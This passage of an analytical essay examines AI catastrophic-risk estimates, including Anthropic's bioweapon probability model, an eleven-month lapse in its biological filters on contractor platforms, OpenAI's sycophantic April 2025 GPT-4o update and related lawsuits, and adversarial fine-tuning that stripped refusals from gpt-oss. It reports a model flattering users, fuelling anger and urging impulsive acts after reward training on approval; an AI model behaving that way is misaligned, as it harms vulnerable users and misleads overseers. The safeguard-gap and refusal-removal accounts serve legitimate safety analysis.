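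AI's share of the total depends on whether the 1–10% range for the chance of success already includes help from AI. Mowshowitz objects that this chance must depend on how much help AI gives. If AI raises it from 5% to 10% and changes nothing else, half of the total is due to AI. If AI also doubles the chance that an actor tries, because the project now looks feasible, the total is four times what it would have been without AI, and AI accounts for three quarters of it. But if the range describes actors working without AI, the published total is only a baseline, and AI's contribution must be added to it.

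Anthropic's rating is meant to describe the risk that AI systems impose. In February the company said that "low" applied both to the risk its models add to that from other developers' models and to the risk from the whole industry if every developer had similar models and practices. Estimating either risk from the three-step estimate requires knowing how much AI changes each step.

### Evidence for the ranges

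In February, Anthropic cited credible evidence that secret weapons programmes exist, and Mowshowitz infers that the first step is probably under way. He thinks 1–10% is too low for large states that believe they could succeed. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company announced in September 2026 that it had blocked research that could have led to biological weapons. The physician Céline Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five cases, all involving scientists. These cases don't establish a rate of attempts, because research that could support a weapon is not necessarily an attempt to build one.

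The estimate of success depends partly on tests of whether a model can substitute for scarce experts. An outside assessment of a later model, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees with Anthropic that the model probably can't. But it finds that this conclusion relies heavily on the judgement of a few people, possibly fewer than ten, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers estimate that human participants in one automated test had two to ten times the model's resources, which could make the model look weaker than it is. They are also troubled that Anthropic reported no independent check of these risks.

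In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) go further and dispute that tacit knowledge, the practical skill people pick up by doing, is as much of a barrier as safety assessments assume. They argue that flawed assessments create a false sense of security and so make the use of biological weapons more likely.

Mowshowitz calls the estimate of 5–20% per decade for the last step "crazy low", especially for accidental release, which has happened before. His objections are all reasons for a higher estimate, but they don't establish the right figure.

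### From probability to expected loss

Comparing this risk with a benefit requires multiplying its probability by the damage it would cause. In *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus*, the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers (2020) estimated the pandemic's cost to the United States alone at about $16 trillion, including lost output and a money value for deaths and lasting ill health. Anthropic estimates that a 1% annual chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damages, which implies a similar scale of damage, tens of trillions, for the event itself. It expects a novel weapon to do at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19.

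The table spreads the expected loss evenly over ten years, without discounting.

| Chance per decade | Expected annual loss, COVID-sized event ($16 trillion) | Expected annual loss, event ten times worse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 (low end) | $80 million | $800 million |
| 1 in 1,000 (geometric mean of the ends) | $1.6 billion | $16 billion |
| 1 in 100 (arithmetic mean of the ends) | $16 billion | $160 billion |
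| 1 in 50 (high end) | $32 billion | $320 billion |

The two middle rows summarise the same range, but their values differ tenfold. The geometric mean, the square root of the product of the two ends, is the natural midpoint for someone who thinks in orders of magnitude. But expected loss is proportional to probability, so an analyst who thinks the two ends equally likely to be right has to use the arithmetic mean. The low end then hardly affects the average, since replacing 1 in 20,000 with zero would lower it by a quarter of one percent.

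Few analysts would consider only the two ends. Suppose instead that each of the three factors could lie anywhere in its range, with equal probability for equal ratios, so a value between 1% and 2% is as likely as one between 5% and 10%. If the factors vary independently, the average total for ten actors is about 1 in 600 per decade. This is nearly twice the geometric mean of the two ends and a sixth of their arithmetic mean.

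The choice between the geometric and arithmetic means could determine a real decision. Suppose the stronger filters against novel weapons that Anthropic considered in February would remove a tenth of the risk in the right-hand column and cost life-sciences researchers $5 billion a year. The filters would fail the test using the geometric mean, which implies that they avert $1.6 billion of harm a year, but pass using the arithmetic mean, which implies $16 billion. A British safety inspector who applied a disproportion factor of ten would require them in either case, since even the lower figure would justify spending up to $16 billion a year.

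### When the average has no limit

All of these figures depend on the assumption that a catastrophe has a typical size, which fat-tailed losses lack. The probability of such losses falls so slowly with size that rare, huge events can dominate the average.

Suppose the chance of a $16 trillion catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 per decade, and each doubling of the damage halves the chance. A $32 trillion event then has a chance of 1 in 2,000, a $64 trillion event 1 in 4,000, and so on. Each size adds the same $16 billion per decade to the expected loss. If the series stops at $64 trillion, the total is $48 billion. If it stops at $1,024 trillion, the total is $112 billion, and if it never stops, the total is infinite. The expected loss therefore depends on the largest event the analyst includes, and there is no data on events that large.

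The economist Martin Weitzman (2009) proved a stronger result, the dismal theorem, in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. He asked how much people today should give up to guarantee one extra unit of consumption in the future. Let *c* be future consumption as a share of today's. In his model, the extra unit is worth *c*^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk, so its value grows without limit as *c* approaches zero. The amount people should be willing to give up depends on the average of *c*^(−η) over all possible futures, and under the theorem's conditions both are infinite.

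Three conditions produce this result:

1. The probability of very bad outcomes falls slowly enough. If *y* is the logarithm of *c*, then *c*^(−η) equals *e*^(−η*y*), which grows exponentially as *y* falls. The average is infinite if the probability of a low *y* shrinks only like a power of its size.
2. The value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero.
3. Nothing puts a floor under consumption.

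The first condition can hold even if the logarithm of consumption follows an ordinary bell curve, because an analyst with limited data doesn't know how wide that curve is. Averaging over the possible widths gives a distribution with fat tails. Weitzman presented the theorem as a warning that cost-benefit results may depend mostly on assumptions about the tail. He did not conclude that society should spend without limit.

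William Nordhaus, another economist, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that Weitzman had made an important point about the choice of distributions, but that many uncertain situations don't meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem requires both a fat tail and a utility function under which people would give up almost everything to remove a minute chance of total ruin, and societies do not behave that way. Nordhaus also stressed that people can learn about a danger and change policy before the worst happens.

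The theorem does not strictly apply to Anthropic's estimate. Mowshowitz reports that the company thinks a pathogen alone, even a novel one, could not plausibly cause human extinction, and he agrees that direct extinction is unlikely. If they are right, the possible loss is limited and the expected loss is finite. Nordhaus's point about learning helps less here than it does with the climate, which changes over decades. Anthropic wrote in February that rare catastrophes of this kind come with few early warnings and are hard to respond to step by step. Much of the expected loss could therefore still come from events far worse than those in the table.

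### Why multiplying can mislead

Multiplying the probabilities is valid if each one assumes the earlier steps have happened. The second figure must be the chance of success for the kind of actor that tries, and the third the chance of use by the kind that succeeds. People who estimate the steps separately tend to picture an average actor at each step, which makes the result too low when the same actors are more likely than average to complete several steps.

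Suppose that nine of ten actors each have a 1% chance of trying and would have a 1% chance of succeeding if they tried, while the tenth has a 50% chance of each. Both averages are 5.9%, well within Anthropic's ranges. Multiplying the averages gives an expected 0.035 successful programmes among the ten actors. The correct figure is 0.25, seven times as many, and almost all of it comes from the tenth actor. The averages don't show that this actor lies outside the stated range.

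Errors in the estimates can also be linked. If Anthropic has underestimated how much its models help, it has probably underestimated both the chance of success and the number of groups that will try. The earlier calculation treated the three factors as independent and gave an average total of about 1 in 600 per decade. If the factors instead rise and fall together within the same ranges, the average is about 1 in 300.

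The three-step model could also be wrong. Suppose an analyst is 95% confident in its figure of 1 in 1,000, but puts the probability at 1 in 20 if the model has missed something important. The overall probability is then 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.05, or about 1 in 290, and nearly three quarters of it comes from the 5% chance of error. The possibility that the model overstates the risk cannot offset this, because correcting that mistake would lower the estimate by at most 1 in 1,000.

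Mowshowitz is suspicious of the method because anyone can make an event look improbable by dividing it into enough unlikely steps. There are only three steps here.

### Eleven months without filters

The August report also describes a real gap in safeguards that a risk model missed. Anthropic uses classifiers, separate filters that block dangerous biological requests and answers. It first deployed models with them in May 2025, but until April 2026 they did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web reports that a setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so no reviewer would have seen a dangerous conversation among the 133 million exchanges.

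Outside vendors vetted the contractors. Anthropic now admits that many vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers it worries about, and that one of them could probably have got a job testing its models.

In February, Anthropic had considered eight ways someone might get sustained help from a model, such as finding a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards), stealing the model or abusing a trusted customer's account. It redacted one, and none of the other seven involved working for a vendor. It also expected effective, publicly known jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in five to ten. In a footnote, it described a period with the filters down as somewhat worse than that, and expected such periods to be rare. The filters on the contractor platforms had been off for about nine months by that February.

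After discovering the gap, Anthropic had a model, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything the contractors and staff had typed. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the other 440 came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 from the safety tests. They found a few conversations with possible harmful uses but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

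That is reassuring about those eleven months but is weaker evidence about a similar gap elsewhere. By a statistical rule of thumb, finding no cases among the roughly 50,000 people with access is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 3 in 50,000. At that upper limit, 6,000 of a hundred million users would be dangerous. This estimate assumes that contractors resemble other users and that the search missed nobody.

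Anthropic corrected its February rating for known weapons to "low" because the earlier assessment had not considered the contractor platforms. It also said that the discovery made other, unknown gaps more likely. In a second failure, which supports that view, a few contractors obtained a key that gave them access to models outside their assigned work, including about two weeks of access to Mythos Preview without biological filters. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and closed the route the same day.

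The three-step estimate for novel weapons has no separate term for safeguards. A failed filter should raise the chance of success, but one can't calculate the increase without knowing how much of that chance depends on AI.

### Other attempts to put a number on catastrophe

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, separates the existing risk from the risk that AI adds. It uses historical cases, expert judgement and the frequency of comparable events to estimate the chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic. In one scenario, AI increases the share of science and engineering graduates able to make a dangerous pathogen by ten percentage points, and also helps them plan an attack. This raises the annual probability of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%. The added risk is equivalent to 12,000 expected deaths a year, or about $100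 billion.

Dividing those losses by the increase of 0.85 percentage points gives the assumed size of an epidemic, about 1.4 million deaths and $12 trillion. That size is fairly close to the COVID-19 figure, but the assumed probability is much higher than Anthropic's. Even the 0.15% a year assumed without help from AI is nearly as high as Anthropic's high end, which works out to 0.2% a year. The two estimates concern different attackers and weapons, and the 1.0% depends on a capability that AI may not have. Readers who disagree can still see which assumption to change.

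Surveys give larger numbers with less reasoning. International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) reports that respondents to a 2026 study put the chance that AI does something catastrophic within five years, such as causing a million deaths, at 20%. The question covered every kind of AI catastrophe, so the answer should exceed an estimate for one kind of weapon. Such answers may also shift with the news. Six years after COVID-19, a United Nations risk survey of 1,300 people in 155 countries found that biological risks and new pandemics had lost more perceived importance than any other risk, while concern about AI had risen sharply. That loss of attention is not evidence that pandemics have become less likely.

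*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure rather than a number. It starts from a standard insurance model that adds up the losses from each event over a period. If events occur at a constant rate, the expected total is that rate multiplied by the length of the period and the average loss, which is the calculation used in the table above. But nobody can estimate the rate or the loss for an event that nobody has imagined, so the paper proposes that one group write detailed scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters assign probabilities and losses to them, in repeated rounds.

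American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. The government has asked them to estimate their losses from a hypothetical radioactive car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta. Carpenter and colleagues expect the procedure to reduce excessive pessimism as well as complacency, because underwriters would challenge implausible scenarios. In Anthropic's case in February, nobody had listed the possibility that a dangerous person would take a job with a vendor. A team whose only task was to invent ways around the filters might have thought of it.

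### Whether the numbers are worth having

Carpenter and colleagues also make the best case against numbers like Anthropic's. Analysts of a new drug know what liver damage looks like and only need to find out how often it happens. Analysts of frontier AI cannot list everything that might go wrong, and Carpenter and colleagues argue that probabilities then lose much of their meaning. A figure such as 1 in 1,000 looks like the result of a count. People can also repeat it without its assumptions and so mistake a guess about ten actors for a fact about the world. The economists' and lawyers' doubts about using cost-benefit analysis for catastrophes have the same source.

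Verbal ratings can be vague, though. Mowshowitz notes that no strict definition separates "very low" from "low" or "medium", and so finds the resulting ratings rather impressionistic. He could challenge Anthropic's estimate step by step only because Anthropic had published one. In February, readers could only judge whether "highly unlikely" sounded right. A range whose ends differ by a factor of 400 is hardly too precise, but replacing it with a single figure or word, without explaining how, creates false precision.

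Putting numbers on only some risks can also distort a comparison. Anthropic says it has no consensus on a specific likelihood for the risk from automated AI research. A company that weighed only the risks with numbers would treat its least understood threat as zero, even though the lack of an estimate is a reason for more caution.

The range is also wide enough to undermine a decision rule. If a regulator set a limit of 1 in 200 per decade, Anthropic's estimate would fall within it using the geometric mean but exceed it using the arithmetic mean. A regulator setting a limit in advance would therefore have to specify how to summarise the uncertainty, and also whether the limit applies to all of the risk or only to the part that AI adds. Anthropic's "societal cost-benefit test" does not specify either.

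## OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 and harms spread over many users

The pandemic in Anthropic's estimates would be a single event that nobody could miss, but a chatbot can also do small amounts of harm across millions of ordinary conversations. In April 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released an update that carried this kind of risk, withdrew it within days, and then published two accounts of what had gone wrong.

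### How the update reached users

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and had since made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. In the last stage of training such an update, the model writes answers to sample prompts, a set of reward signals scores them, and OpenAI adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with fresher data and changes to how the model used memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

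Before the launch, OpenAI ran the model through offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who got the new version with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. Expert testers inside the company also chatted with the model. Some worried about a change in its tone and style, and some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but no test in the launch process measured it.

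OpenAI says it had to decide whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update because of the positive signals from users.

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it had recognized a problem. The model was flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" in a longer account on May 2.

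### Measured approval and unmeasured doubt

| Evidence before launch | What it indicated | Part in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Generally good results | Supported the launch |
| A/B test | Users liked the update | Decided the matter |
| Expert testers | The tone had changed and something felt off | Overruled |
| Tests for sycophancy | None in the launch process | None |

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs-up feedback, which its A/B tests also measure, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well in a test of approval, whether or not its answers are good for users. The testers' unease was vague, but the model had not been trained to please them.

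OpenAI's decision wasn't foolish. A company that stopped for every vague feeling would release very little, and OpenAI could reverse this update, unlike the publication of a model's weights. But it could have asked the testers to work out what was bothering them, or extended the trial by two weeks while everyone else kept the old version. Under the courts' necessity question, either would have been a less harmful option that kept nearly all of the benefit. The benefit was also modest by OpenAI's own estimate, since it had expected the update to be too subtle to announce.

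Until then, the safety tests that could block a launch had focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI promised to also treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if it could not measure them precisely and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and publish known limitations even with minor updates.

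This shifts the burden of proof, because a doubt can now stop a release without measurements to support it. But OpenAI did not say how strong the doubt must be, and it did not give the testers a veto. Another remedy was to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which should catch flattery only if users eventually tire of it.

### Why a small trial misses a small harm

OpenAI had a figure for the benefit but not for the harm because a small increase in a rare harm is hard to detect in a trial. Suppose that 0.15% of users show signs of planning suicide in an ordinary week, and that a new version raises the figure to 0.165%. In a trial with 100,000 users on each version, about 150 people would show such signs on the old version and 165 on the new. Chance alone often produces a gap of that size. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual standard of statistical significance,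 a company would need about 1.1 million users on each version.

Suppose the same update also raises the share of satisfied users from 60% to 62%. A trial with fewer than 10,000 users on each version could detect that change, so an honest and competent trial can detect the benefit but not the harm. Among ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025, the hypothetical increase in harm would still affect 75,000 more people a week.

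None of those 75,000 cases would look unusual, because people despaired before chatbots existed. Neither a doctor nor a relative could tell which cases the update had caused. Users may not complain, since they are unlikely to notice sycophancy when it happens, according to research cited in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026). Someone may also confide in a chatbot for hours because they are already unwell, which makes cause and effect easy to confuse.

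The delay before harms appear makes this worse. A friendship may take months to fail, and by then the company may have replaced the model several times. The people at a launch meeting have only a few days or weeks of data. The law may not address these harms either, since some AI laws cover only single large incidents.

### 1.2 million people a week

Six months after the rollback, OpenAI published its first estimates of the percentage of weekly users who show signs of serious distress, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*, so these percentages represent large numbers of people.

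| Possible signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |

Some people belong in more than one row, so the rows can't simply be added together.

These figures measure how common the signs are among users, not how many people ChatGPT harmed. Many of the 1.2 million may have been suicidal before they used it, and the model may have helped some of them by pointing them to a crisis line. Estimating harm would require knowing how the same people would have fared with a different model, or with none. If a worse version pushed one in a thousand of them towards a suicide attempt, it would affect 1,200 people a week. Withholding a better version that would have kept the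 same number from an attempt would do as much harm.

The prevalence is uncertain. OpenAI warns that with such rare events, small differences in measurement can greatly change the result. Suppose the true share is 0.1%, and a detection system catches nine in ten of those users but wrongly flags six in every 10,000 of the others. It would report 0.15%, and 40% of the people it flagged would be false alarms.

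OpenAI calls these conversations extremely rare. The average user is extremely unlikely to have one, but a company deciding whether to release an update to everyone also has to consider how many occur in total.

OpenAI also estimated that the latest update to GPT-5, GPT-4o's successor, had cut the rate of answers that fell short of the company's standards by 65–80% across these areas. Clinicians who compared answers to difficult conversations found 39–52% fewer undesirable answers from the updated model than from GPT-4o, though they agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time. These figures measure the quality of answers, not users' health. The more important change for future decisions may be that OpenAI added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to the standard safety tests for new models. In April, research on emotional reliance had not been part of the launch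 process.

### What the experiments found

A month before the update, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* on 981 people they had asked to use GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers used standard questionnaires to measure loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. Four of them worked at OpenAI, so the company had ways to measure some of these effects, although a four-week study is slow compared with a typical product launch.

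On average, participants became slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. The study had no control group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season might explain both changes. People who spoke to ChatGPT ended up 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely on a four-point scale than people who typed, but this advantage faded with heavy use. Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier and more dependent on it. However, they chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than resulted from it.

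Flattery has a clearer effect on people's judgement. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first tested how often 11 leading models, including GPT-4o, endorsed users' actions, and found that they did so 49% more often than humans. The test included 2,000 posts by people whom other Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

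The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or one that disapproved of their actions. On seven-point scales, those who got the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the quality of its answers 9% higher and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher.

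This is similar to the pattern that misled OpenAI, with approval and harm rising together. Some of the harm also falls on a friend or partner who never gets an apology and can't click thumbs-down because they aren't part of the conversation. However, Cheng and colleagues' experiments had no neutral model for comparison, because participants often took "neutral" answers as agreement. Part of the gap may therefore come from the disapproving model making people humbler. Each participant also had only one conversation, and most of the measures were of what people intended to do.

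For *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran a three-week main experiment. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal problems. The sycophantic group was less satisfied with its real-world social interactions than the neutral group, averaging 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale.

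The standardised effect, which is the gap between the groups divided by the spread of individual scores, was small, at 0.20. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 58% of the sycophantic group would fall below the neutral group's average, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The researchers had classed the measure as exploratory. They had also picked topics on which uncritical support could do harm, so the effect in everyday use may be smaller. They found no significant difference in time spent with other people, intellectual humility, feeling understood by other people or emotional well-being. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

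The third long experiment varied the AI's affection instead of its agreement with users. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, altered the internal workings of Llama 3.1, an openly available model, to make it seek or avoid a relationship with its users. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to one of these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday, and another 1,506 people had a single conversation. At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the difference had shrunk to four points, yet these users reported an average of six points more sadness when conversations ended. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one additional person came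 to want the AI more while liking it less.

None of this measurably changed mental health. After a month, users of the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions differed by 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health and 0.04 in social health, neither distinguishable from zero. People who discussed personal matters ended up 0.06 standard deviations worse in emotional health than those who discussed politics. The politics group did 0.09 standard deviations better than people who had only one conversation, but the researchers had not assigned people to those two groups at random.

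Kirk and colleagues also found that short-term ratings overstate how much people will like a relationship-seeking model later. An update that makes a model friendlier, like OpenAI's, could therefore look better in an A/B test lasting a few days than it would after a month.

Together, the experiments suggest small effects on judgement and attachment, and little or no effect on the average user's well-being over three or four weeks. They can provide little evidence about the rare severe cases, because at OpenAI's rate of 0.15%, a trial with 1,000 participants would include only one or two people with signs of suicidal planning in any given week.

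How to add up the small effects is open to dispute. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that they can add up to something meaningful across hundreds of millions of users. But a fifth of a point of satisfaction, multiplied by 100 million people, isn't obviously equivalent to any number of ruined friendships, and most of those people would not notice the change. Anyone who counts small harms must also count small benefits, such as feeling better after a conversation, which the sycophantic group in the same experiment consistently reported. Multiplying by the number of users increases both totals, so it doesn't show which is larger.

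### The lawsuits

Courts deal with the severe cases one at a time. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old boy sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his suicide. In November two legal groups filed seven more suits in California on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had killed themselves. According to the Japanese case tracker Remember Who Did What, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o early despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. That allegation concerns the original 2024 launch, not the April 2025 update. The tracker lists all of these cases as ongoing. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the complaints.

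More lawsuits followed in 2026. In June a Canadian mother sued OpenAI over her daughter's suicide (The Straits Times, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, 2026). In July Carroll (*Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*, 2026) described a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that the chatbot encouraged his manic thinking. On October 14 eight American states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT harms children and that the company deceives their parents. Two days later Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. Later that month the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued over her death, alleging that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied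 To ChatGPT*).

OpenAI has responded mainly by changing the product. A week after the first of these suits, it said it was starting to send some conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which it said apply safety guidelines more consistently. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that the company also planned stronger protections for teenagers and was consulting more than 90 physicians in 30 countries. The October update to GPT-5 continued this work.

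A lawsuit ties the harm to a named person and a date, and often includes a transcript, which makes it much harder for a company to ignore than a percentage. But the suits are little help in estimating how often such harm occurs, and they cover only the worst outcomes, because people don't sue over smaller harms such as never receiving an apology. If litigation is the main outside pressure on developers, they will have good reason to work on suicide and psychosis, and much less reason to work on the milder effects that the experiments detected.

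### Whether a list of harms would have stopped the launch

On April 21, 2025, three days before OpenAI began its rollout, Anthropic published *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms*, a framework for assessing harms that fall short of catastrophe. It lists five kinds of impact: physical, psychological, economic, societal, and on individual autonomy. For each, staff consider factors such as likelihood, scale, the people affected, duration, causality, how much the technology contributes, and whether mitigation is feasible. The framework, which supplements the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, calls for "proportionate safeguards" and also treats excessive caution as a problem. Anthropic says this kind of analysis helped it cut unnecessary refusals by 45% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

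If OpenAI had worked through this list in the week before launch, it would have had to ask, under the psychological heading, how a change in tone might affect a person in distress. The likelihood of harm was unknown, but the change would reach up to 500 million people a week, some of them in crisis. The cause of any particular injury would be hard to prove, although the model's words would clearly have contributed. Mitigation was easy because the old version was still running. These answers suggest that a delay would have done little harm, and they might well have led OpenAI to notice that it had no test for sycophancy and to run one. A decent test would probably have caught behaviour that was plain to the company after two days of public use.

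However, OpenAI already knew about the danger. Its staff had discussed it, and its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. The company still had no measurement of the danger and no rule for what to do without one. Anthropic's list provides neither. It has no weights or thresholds, and it does not specify who decides or what happens when the likelihood is unknown, so a team could write "unknown" and launch anyway. The causality factor could even reduce the weight given to a diffuse harm, since its cause is nearly always uncertain.

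OpenAI's later rule, which allows a qualitative doubt to block a launch, comes closer to what was needed. It would work better alongside a list like Anthropic's, which requires someone to raise the doubt. The company also has to use the list when it makes the decision. Anthropic's list was ten months old when the company left self-harm, delusions and sycophancy out of its February 2026 risk-benefit determination.

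## OpenAI's open-weight release of August 2025 and the comparison with rival models

On August 5, 2025, OpenAI released the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which anyone can download, change and build products on. OpenAI cannot take these models back, whereas it could undo its GPT-4o update within days because that model ran on its own computers. It defended the release partly by comparing the larger model with models that rivals had already published. Any developer could defend a release in the same way, so it matters whether the comparison is sound.

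### What a developer gives up

Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can no longer filter requests or ban users. The main protection it can still provide is training the model to refuse dangerous requests, and users can undo that training. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues undid it in gpt-oss at OpenAI before the release, as they report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). After some further training, the model refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. The researchers note that people had already put "uncensored" versions of other open models online.

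People have made versions of open models without safeguards, but the existence of these versions doesn't prove that anyone has used them to cause harm. OpenAI can see what customers type into its hosted models, so it has been able to publish reports on hackers who misused them. Nobody can monitor how people use open models on private computers, so the small number of known cases of misuse is weak evidence that these models are harmless.

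The loss of control also makes open models useful. A hospital can run one on its own machines without sending patient records to anybody, and a company can adapt one to its work. The larger gpt-oss model fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics chip, and the smaller one needs only 16 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) singles out global health, where privacy and cost can matter a lot. On a test of realistic health conversations, gpt-oss-120b nearly matched o3, a widely used closed model from OpenAI. It is less reliable on some other subjects. Without internet access, it answered factual questions about people wrongly 49% of the time, compared with 36% for o4-mini, another closed model.

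### A test by deliberate misuse

Errors of that kind played no part in the formal risk decision. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its voluntary policy on catastrophic risk, covers only severe harm, meaning that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that economic losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars. A model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in making known biological or chemical weapons, beyond what they could have done with the tools of 2021. OpenAI must then have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys the model. A model with removable safeguards seems unlikely to meet that condition, so the decision on gpt-oss depended largely on whether it was below High.

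An attacker could alter the released model, so testing only that version would not have answered this. Wallace and colleagues therefore took the role of an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They trained one version of gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement, the framework's other category, because the model was far from High capability in it.

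The biology tests covered the stages of making a biological threat, hands-on laboratory knowledge and the ability to find mistakes in experimental procedures. The cybersecurity tests were hacking competitions and exercises in which a model had to break into a simulated network.

| The altered gpt-oss-120b against | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | One point ahead on one internal test, behind on the rest, about level on outside tests | Slightly behind |
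| Rival open models | Generally ahead, often narrowly | No comparison |
| Human experts | Ahead on some written questions, behind at debugging procedures | No measured baseline |

No model completed any network exercise without help. The extra training in hacking made little difference, because gpt-oss mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or abandoning a promising approach too early. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, concluded that even the altered versions were below High in both areas.

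OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount of some biological data. This precaution mattered less than OpenAI might have hoped, as gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which had not had that reduction. Wallace and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring, since an attacker might gain little by putting the data back.

OpenAI's testing of gpt-oss was far more demanding than the usual practice for open models, which was to report how often the unaltered model refused unsafe requests. But "worst-case" is too strong a description of it. In its own framework, OpenAI treats any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound, because techniques improve. If later tests of a hosted model give a worse result, OpenAI can add safeguards. Later tests of gpt-oss could also show that the first estimate was too low, but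 OpenAI could not add safeguards to copies that people had already downloaded.

### What outsiders could check

OpenAI asked METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its method. The reviewers made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked as most urgent. For example, it added training on faulty laboratory procedures and wrote a new test using procedures that aren't available online.

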